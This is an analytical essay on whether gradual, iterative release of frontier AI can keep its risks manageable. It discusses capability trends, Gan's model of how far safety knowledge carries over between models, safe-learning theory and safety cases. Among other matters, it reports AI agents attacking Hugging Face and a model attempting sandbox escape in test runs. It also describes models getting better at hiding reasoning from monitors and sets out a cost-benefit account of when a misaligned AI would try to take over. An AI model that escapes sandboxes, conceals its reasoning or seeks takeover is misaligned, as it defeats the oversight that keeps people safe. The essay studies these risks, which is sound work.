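Scores have risen fairly smoothly on the broadest measure of capability, the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The best score was about 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch reports since September 2024.

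Scores on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, jumped between releases. In this test a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September.

These two records are consistent. A game that takes many correct steps behaves like the sandbox example, so steady gains in the underlying skill can produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. An index built from many tests averages out these surges because they happen at different times. But someone who wants to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing doesn't have that averaging, and may see a sudden jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

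On the day of its release, Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 63% came from the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. So a large gain can come from the software around a model, without a new model. This partly helps the defenders, since outside users try many more combinations of model and software than a developer can. It also means a developer's tests before release may understate what its model can do a few months later.

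The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this is a new, faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the 4.7-month figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, with a fixed limit on how much text they may process. The tasks come from a narrow set, and only two models exceeded the trends. Still, anyone who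 prepared for the November trend would have underestimated progress twice within months, in the skill that models use to break out of closed environments.

For longer tasks in general, METR found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, while Anthropic's more recent estimate is roughly four. The difference compounds quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 6 months | Over 12 months |
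|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times | 8 times |

Releasing more often makes each step smaller, as Robert Trager pointed out. At a four-month doubling time and one release every 2.6 months, task length grows about 1.6 times per release. Smaller steps help with failures that appear quickly but do little about slow ones. If a harm takes a year to surface, models can handle tasks eight times as long by the time the developer learns of it, however many models it has released in the meantime.

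### Google DeepMind's assumption

The most careful defence of continuity comes from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. The paper uses this assumption to justify testing its safety methods step by step and preparing for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale, rather than making today's methods safe for a system of unlimited ability. For example, developers would strengthen sandboxes before models become able to copy themselves out.

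Shah and colleagues give iterative deployment a role in extrapolating capability trends. A developer first has to know what its current models can do, and users may discover an ability the company has missed. This role is more modest than correcting harms after they occur. For the severe risks their paper covers, Shah and colleagues say developers cannot wait to see the harm before deciding how to prevent it.

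Their evidence is mainly about test scores. Technologies that many people are working to improve have rarely made large jumps, partly because progress on one subproblem leaves others as bottlenecks. Researchers have also had fair success using smaller models to predict larger models' results on broad tests. In one study they cite, predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points when extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power. That is accurate enough for planning a budget but not for ruling out a dangerous ability.

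Shah and colleagues can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. For instance, a model should not go from completely incapable of a task to reliable at it in one step, and a sudden gain should be confined to a narrow skill. On the whole, progress in 2026 meets these conditions. ARC-AGI-3 scores passed through 30% as they rose, and the broad index shows no leap. Frequency is the condition most in doubt, since the surprises in hacking and in ARC-AGI-3 came within a few months of each other.

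Even if the assumption is right, it isn't enough to defend gradual release, because it doesn't limit how fast capabilities improve in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will take over much of AI research and speed it up enormously. A year's worth of gains would then arrive in a few weeks, even though progress remained smooth relative to research effort. They answer that AI would have to do much of the safety work too, so that it also speeds up. That could work for laboratory research, but not for most of what developers learn from deployment. An illness, a lawsuit or a change in how firms hire that takes a year to unfold will still take a year. As AI research speeds up, developers can therefore learn less from use before reaching the next level of capability.

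### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects roughly this acceleration. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that the systems of the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and will increasingly drive their own development. He is comparing these jumps with the progress since mid-2023, when OpenAI's early results convinced him that models trained to reason would keep improving. His "jumps" therefore cover several years and are compatible with a steady curve. He attributes most progress to the growth of computing power. He bases the forecast on internal results that outsiders can't check.

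Pachocki's essay casts more doubt on the idea that behaviour changes smoothly. He describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and says that results become harder to interpret as models become more capable. Current methods also improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, so a model may be changing most in ways that no test measures. The basic difficulty is that a model has to generalise the values it learns in training to situations that look less and less like its training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to one boundary they had been taught, by not trying to manipulate people, but ignored the spirit of others.

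Pachocki also writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on an important safeguard, monitoring its models' written reasoning, is "progressively diminishing". Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has avoided training on this text so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

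The decline has been smooth so far, and OpenAI noticed it, as defenders of iterative deployment would hope. Pachocki also thinks that OpenAI may find ways to reverse it, and he reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI could learn from the reasoning of earlier models only because those models wrote it out. If a later model can plan a break-in without writing the plan down, the monitor has no written plan to detect, and its good record with earlier models is weak evidence that it will catch the later one. Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, even though his company has argued that it can make each system safe by learning from the last.

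### Models the public has not used

The public also encounters new models later than developers do, because developers use them internally before release. OpenAI's staff, for example, used the long-running model and tested GPT-6.1 Astra while the public had access to neither. Developers don't regularly publish how far their best internal models are ahead of their public ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and it probably varies.

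If the public model is six months behind the developer's internal one, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the internal model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. Schools, courts and security teams are then adapting to a less capable system than the one the developer already has.

Caution widens this gap, because each extra month of internal testing protects the public from faults but also leaves it a month further behind. The two benefits that defenders claim for gradual release, error correction and time to adapt, can therefore conflict. The gap matters most if internal models speed up the work on their successors. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting that some teams used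 to do for colleagues. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours, so this is well short of research without humans. But the models doing this work affect the pace of progress even if no one outside the company ever uses them.

### How much safety knowledge survives

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan proposes a simple formula for how lessons carry over. He studies a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, ranges from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the monthly risk of catastrophe by e^(−S), so adding ln 2 to S halves the risk.

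Under Gan's transfer law, a capability gain of ΔF leaves only the fraction

e^(−dΔF)

of existing safety knowledge still useful. If d is 0, everything carries over. If d = ln 2, half survives a gain of 1 and about 71% survives a gain of 0.5.

Losing half the knowledge is much worse than losing half the protection, because S is the logarithm of the risk reduction. Knowledge that had cut the risk 64-fold would cut it only 8-fold after a capability gain of 1. In Gan's main scenario, the final model needs at least a 57-fold reduction to stay under a monthly limit on risk. A laboratory that learned everything at the start and then lost half of it would have to begin with a 57²-fold reduction, which is more than 3,000-fold.

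Under the law, one big jump in capability also destroys exactly as much old knowledge as many small steps that add up to it, so ten gains of 0.1 destroy as much as a single gain of 1. Gradual progress helps only because the laboratory can learn something new between the steps. This fits the finding of Besbes and colleagues that the total amount of change limits a learner.

If knowledge fades, a laboratory might do better to postpone its safety research and carry it out with stronger models. OpenAI's remark that its best safety work came from its most capable models points the same way. Gan compares an early pause, starting at date t₁, with a later one of the same length, starting at t₂. After either pause the laboratory resumes the same path of development, which ends at date T. The early pause leaves less total risk when

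∫[t₁ to t₂] λ(u) (1 − e^(−z₁(u))) du + E₂ − E₁ > ∫[t₂ to T] λ(u) (e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))) du.

Here λ(u) is the monthly risk at date u without any pause, z₁(u) and z₂(u) are the amounts of knowledge from the early and late pauses that are still useful then, and E₁ and E₂ are the risks of running the existing model during each pause. The left side is what the laboratory loses by waiting, because it goes without protection between the two dates and may spend its pause running a more dangerous model. The right side is the extra protection that the fresher knowledge from the late pause gives afterwards.

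Gan works this out for a 12-month pause in a development period that would otherwise last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many researchers would put the risk far lower.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge kept over the whole period | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
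|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting brings a noticeable gain only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about 3 points. Losing half the knowledge causes a loss of 12 to 16 points, so in this scenario, whether lessons carry over matters much more than when the laboratory learns them.

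Nobody has measured d. The formula also assumes that knowledge fades smoothly, so it doesn't cover safeguards that fail all at once, like the flawed sandbox. Developers could collect some of the missing evidence by running an old safeguard, unchanged, on each new model. If the safeguard reduced violations 64-fold on the old model and 32-fold on the new one, it would have kept ln 32 / ln 64, or five-sixths, of its value in Gan's terms. Repeating this test with each release would test the fifth premise more directly than any capability index can.

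## Harms that cannot be undone

Many harms are permanent for the people who suffer them but don't prevent developers from correcting their systems. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's bad medical advice, the developer can still repair the chatbot. The defenders' sixth premise, that none of the failures is beyond recovery, concerns losses that would leave nobody able to make such corrections. The usual example is an AI system that permanently escapes human control.

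### Fifty releases at a risk of 1%

Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing such a loss, independently of the others. The chance of making 50 releases without one is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At OpenAI's recent pace of one main model every 2.6 months, a single developer would take almost 11 years to make 50 releases. Five developers at that pace would together take a little over two years.

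| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 10 releases | 50 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

If every release carries the same risk of disaster, disaster is certain in the long run. To have a good chance of avoiding it indefinitely, developers have to reduce the risk fast enough that the risks of all future releases add up to a small number. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every release, the total is 2%, and the chance of never having a disaster is about 98%.

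Even an excellent bandit learner doesn't improve that quickly. In the earlier example, UCB1 chose the worse arm about 200 times in 10,000 rounds, which is very good by the standard of regret. If each of those choices also had a 1% chance of ending the run, UCB1 would reach the last round only about 13% of the time. A better algorithm can't eliminate this risk entirely, because even the best bandit learners still choose bad arms occasionally.

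The regret bound for UCB1 doesn't cover harms that cannot be undone, because a learner that ends the run in round 100 of 10,000 also loses the reward it would have collected in the other 9,900 rounds.

The 61% chance of surviving 50 releases assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. If the risk per release is equally likely to be zero or 2%, depending on whether today's alignment methods work, the first release still carries a 1% risk, but the chance of surviving all 50 rises to 68%. Surviving them would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, 50 releases without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 6% per release. And whatever the risk was, anyone alive to look back on the record would find no disaster in it.

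### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) proves a more general result about agents whose actions can permanently change their situation. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current situation. The paper shows that if an agent is guaranteed to become optimal in this sense in every environment a computer could simulate, it will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

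To see why, suppose the agent has never pulled a certain lever. In some possible environment, everything the agent has seen so far would be exactly the same, but pulling the lever would bring enormous rewards from then on. An agent that never pulled it would do badly there, so an agent guaranteed to do well in every environment has to pull it eventually. The same reasoning applies to every other course of action, including the ones that destroy the agent.

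The proof assumes that the agent never gets close to the highest possible reward, since an agent that already had it would have no reason to explore. The proof also depends on the guarantee covering a very wide range of environments. A designer who can rule out some of them in advance can build an agent that explores less.

The theorem shows that learners can't rely on trial and error alone to learn which trials are deadly. They also need some knowledge from elsewhere, which is what Wildavsky called anticipation. The theorem doesn't imply that AI development will end in disaster, because no AI developer is trying to be optimal in every conceivable world.

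### A learner that can refuse to act

Two recent papers examine how much outside knowledge is enough. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can always refuse to act. In each round, the agent sees a situation described by n numbers and either follows a policy it already has (commits) or refuses to act (abstains). Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information about what reward committing would have given. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited.

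The agent knows one kind of situation in which its policy works, and the model places this at the origin, the point where all n numbers are 0. The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation x is. Similar situations have similar payoffs, in the sense that for any two situations x and x′ the payoffs r from committing satisfy

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where L is a fixed number.

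Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. Suppose the payoff from committing is 1 − ‖x‖, and the distance ‖x‖ is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. An agent that commits in the first round without looking at the situation therefore has infinite expected regret, although half the time it loses only 1. Standard bandit algorithms have this problem because they start by trying every arm.

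Caution provably isn't always enough. Suppose all the situations in a run of 1,000 rounds are at distance 1,000, and L is 1. Committing might give a reward of 1 every time or a loss of 999 every time, and the agent can find out which only by committing. If the two cases are equally likely, an agent that tries once has an expected regret of about 500, because half the time it loses 999. An agent that never tries also has an expected regret of 500, because half the time it misses a reward of 1 in each of the 1,000 rounds. Whatever the agent does, its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

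Between these extremes, the agent can learn safely by staying near what it knows. Since the payoff is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance, committing at distance d can't lose more than L × d. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the origin and commits inside it unless its data show that committing is harmful. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee weakens when very unfamiliar situations are common or n is large.

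This is a reasonable model of a cautious developer that releases only systems close to ones it understands, but several of its conditions are doubtful for frontier AI. The model requires similar systems to behave similarly, but a sandbox with one hidden flaw can hold against one system and fail completely against the next. It also requires situations to keep coming from the same distribution, even though each new system is further from the familiar ones than the last. Finally, abstaining must be safe, but if a developer holds back a system, a careless rival may still release one.

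The guarantee also does not ensure that the agent survives. The trusted region is larger for longer runs, so the agent accepts bigger single losses when it can spread them over more rounds. The model also assumes that no loss, however large, ends the run.

### A learner that can ask for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, start from what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess.

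Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor, who shows what they would do whenever the agent asks. The agent begins with no knowledge, can't start again after a mistake, and may never see the same situation twice. It asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero, and that it needs help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. So a learner can become self-sufficient even where some mistakes are permanent, provided someone else already knows how to avoid them.

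Learning can be extremely slow, though. If n numbers describe each situation, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constant factors, the agent needs 10,000 rounds to bring its average regret per round down to 0.1 when n = 1, and 10²² rounds when n = 10.

It is also hard to say who the mentor for frontier AI would be. A robot surgeon can learn from an experienced human surgeon, but nobody has experience of safely releasing a system more capable than any that exists. Human experts can still answer narrower questions, such as whether an agent should have access to a hospital's records. To decide whether to release the system at all, developers have to rely on familiar systems and good arguments.

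### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI developers will face a decision like this and almost certainly get it wrong. Researchers can develop and test safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. Somebody will eventually build a system strong enough to do so, and the methods will then have to work in a situation where nobody could test them. If they fail, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

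The argument holds even if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, because one of them will still be the first that could win. Gradual progress may make that system easier to understand in advance, but it doesn't give anyone a second attempt.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined the idea in *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024). He ties it to the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four ways in which this could be true:

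- a single AI could take over without help from other AIs;
- a group of AIs could do it together, and would be able to coordinate;
- many AIs could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power at about the same time;
- many AIs could do it without coordinating, by seeking power over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly prevent any single AI from ever being in a position to take over, and should try to. He thinks the other cases are harder to avoid if superhuman AI agents work throughout the economy. The two cases without coordination are especially relevant to systems that share training data and methods, since a shared flaw could lead them all to seek power without contacting each other.

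To succeed on a critical first try, people would only need to have solved alignment well enough that the AI doesn't try to take over given the opportunities it has. By then, they could have learned a lot from weaker systems. First attempts at hard things do sometimes succeed. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after an earlier crew had rehearsed everything except the landing. How much rehearsals help depends on how closely they resemble the real thing, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that no rehearsal can reproduce a real opportunity for an AI to take over.

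They are right that a single fatal failure would end the learning, but their near-certainty that it will happen needs further arguments about how hard alignment is, since a critical try may be risky or fairly safe. Defenders of iterative deployment still have to explain why the first critical try would succeed, because they can't rely on correcting a fatal failure afterwards.

### Small failures as warnings

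Defenders of iterative deployment reply that a misaligned AI is unlikely to go straight from perfect behaviour to taking over the world, so developers should see clumsy attempts by weaker systems first and have time to respond.

This requires that dangerous systems act before they are likely to succeed. Suppose an AI would gain G from a successful takeover and lose C if it tried and failed, perhaps because its developer would retrain it. If it weighs these up, it should try only when its chance of success, p, satisfies

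pG > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (G + C).

If an AI system has nine times as much to gain from misbehaving as to lose, it will try as soon as its chance of success exceeds 10%, and most early attempts will fail. If it has nine times as much to lose, it will wait until its chance exceeds 90%, and its first attempt will probably succeed. Severe penalties for misbehaviour may therefore reduce the number of failed attempts that serve as warnings.

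So far, models have not waited to misbehave until people could no longer stop them. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and left a long record for investigators. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. These incidents are good evidence for defenders of iterative deployment, since the failures were visible and came from systems that could not have overpowered humanity.

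But this evidence is about current models, and developers are training later ones partly on what they learned from these incidents. The warnings will stop whether that training removes the tendency itself or only the careless attempts, so developers will find it hard to tell whether the danger has passed. The defenders' reply therefore depends on repairs that still work on a system strong enough to succeed in such an attempt.

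### Economic models of the best pace

Economists have found that even when some mistakes are permanent, whether society should adopt AI slowly depends on how people learn about the danger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to go back. People learn by waiting, and become more confident with each year without bad news. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. When the possible damage grows with the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose.

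Joshua Gans (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that people learn about harms mostly from real use, so they learn little by waiting. Faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, so that regulators can react. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it later.

A small example shows how the advice changes. Suppose a technology is safe with probability 80%, and full use of a safe technology is worth 1 a year for ten years. If it is dangerous, full use causes a permanent loss of 100. Society can adopt it fully now, run a trial at a tenth of full scale for a year, or wait a year. After the trial or the wait, it goes ahead only if it has learned that the technology is safe. The expected results are:

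| How people learn about the danger | Adopt fully now | Trial first | Wait first |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find out within a year, even without using it | −12 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Only by using it, and a trial does a tenth of the harm | −12 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Only by using it, and even a trial does all the harm | −12 | −12.7 | 0 |

If knowledge about a technology comes with time, it is best to wait before using it. If that knowledge comes from use, it is best to run a trial, provided the trial can contain the harm. If no trial can contain the harm, it is best never to use the technology, unless someone finds another way to learn about it.

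People learn about AI both by using it and by taking time to observe and study it. Developers discovered how agents behave in a real workplace by letting staff use them. Effects on young people's careers take years to appear, however many people use the system, and researchers can study the inner workings of an existing model without building a stronger one.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. The firm learns more both as it scales up and as time passes. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

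Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap, so it may go slower if it has private reasons for concern. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society benefits when the firm holds back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, given that the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, this is the only policy with the best worst case that the regulator will still want to follow later.

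The result concerns the form of the rule and doesn't establish how low regulators should set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a lot without causing significant harm. The current version of their paper dates from early June 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. A regulator following Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy would have had reason to lower the limit that summer.

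OpenAI has since proposed something similar. According to a Greek account, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. They argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it became too advanced for people to understand.

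Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore let a developer make its models much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

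### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had helped OpenAI carry out iterative deployment, made the most direct attack on it in 2026. He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its policy for severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October he resigned and published an essay in the *Atlantic*, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. The Indian Express took the headline of its article, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, from his best-known sentence.

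Robinson's full sentence about trial and error is conditional. He wrote that OpenAI's approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that abilities are growing while alignment remains unsolved. "If this is the situation," he continued, the time for trial and error is over. His complaint is compatible with the view that the method worked well for GPT-2 and the early versions of ChatGPT.

Robinson is right that iterative deployment guarantees failures, since it relies on learning from them. Its defenders accept this and expect the failures to stay small. Robinson doubts that they will, and argues that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any nuclear meltdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. That failure is more worrying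 than most because iterative deployment relies on being able to stop a system that misbehaves.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him calling for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also says that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need "new science" to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. In the economists' terms, he wants developers to stop scaling up and learn by waiting, at least until they have a method they can trust.

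OpenAI answered that its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and its improved monitoring. OpenAI did pause, and the pauses were costly. But this reply doesn't defend trial and error, and it is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark a few weeks later about confronting reality. If OpenAI can learn whether a model is safe only by confronting reality, it can't be sure beforehand that it can manage the model.

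### Arguments made in advance

The main proposed replacement for trial and error is the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for advanced AI when the idea was still unusual, and applied them to both developing and deploying a system.

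In September 2026, a few days after the agent in training had reached a public chatbot, OpenAI adopted the idea as a goal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

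The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines for training, containing and monitoring models. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should track how often models realise they are being tested. They should let their strongest models attack the sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A serious alert should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

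IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is better than leaving the decision to one executive, although everyone with a veto would still work for OpenAI.

The September guidelines covered only training. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI said these requirements slow its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but was unsure whether even that would be enough.

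One of the outside assessments that began in November shows what such an argument might contain. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's safeguards;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

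If the last claim is false, the second and third lose much of their value, because models may have subverted safeguards without anyone noticing. The last claim may also be true of one model but not the next, given the decline in monitoring that Pachocki described.

A developer can't replace the argument with a good record. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to show that the risk is below 0.1% per release. But an argument can contain mistakes, and this limits how much it can prove. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If q is the probability that the argument is flawed, the total risk is

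(1 − q) × (risk if the argument is sound) + q × (risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a safety case estimates the risk of irreversible harm from a release at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then about 0.51%, some 50 times the estimate, and the chance of getting through 50 such releases without irreversible harm is about 77%. Lowering the estimate further would barely reduce the total risk. The developer would do better to look for flaws in the argument, for instance by paying outsiders to attack it.

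### What aviation and nuclear power learned from accidents

Robinson wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as wanting "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that an ordinary human mistake can't cause a disaster.

Tom's Hardware points out that those industries learned much of their caution from disasters. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure until the metal cracked. Aircraft designers everywhere learned about metal fatigue from the result. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect plants and share lessons. Britain began to require safety cases for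 offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

This history helps the defenders to some extent. The industries known for careful planning also experimented, and thousands of people died as they learned, so it is misleading to contrast them with a reckless industry that experiments. But each crash destroyed one aircraft, and people could still investigate, ground the other aircraft and change the design. Aviation met the sixth premise, so its success doesn't show that trial and error would work for a technology that didn't meet it.

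Robinson's comparison has a related weakness. Engineers can make a convincing safety case for a new airliner partly because they have decades of accident reports and a good understanding of metal, fuel and air. AI developers have nothing comparable for a system that could take over, and they can't collect reports of past takeovers to learn from. They could still copy many of these industries' practices, such as giving inspectors the power to stop operations and investigating near misses as seriously as accidents.

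A safety case can also be prepared without careful thinking. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but a review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this belief, and missed the fire hazard it should have revealed.
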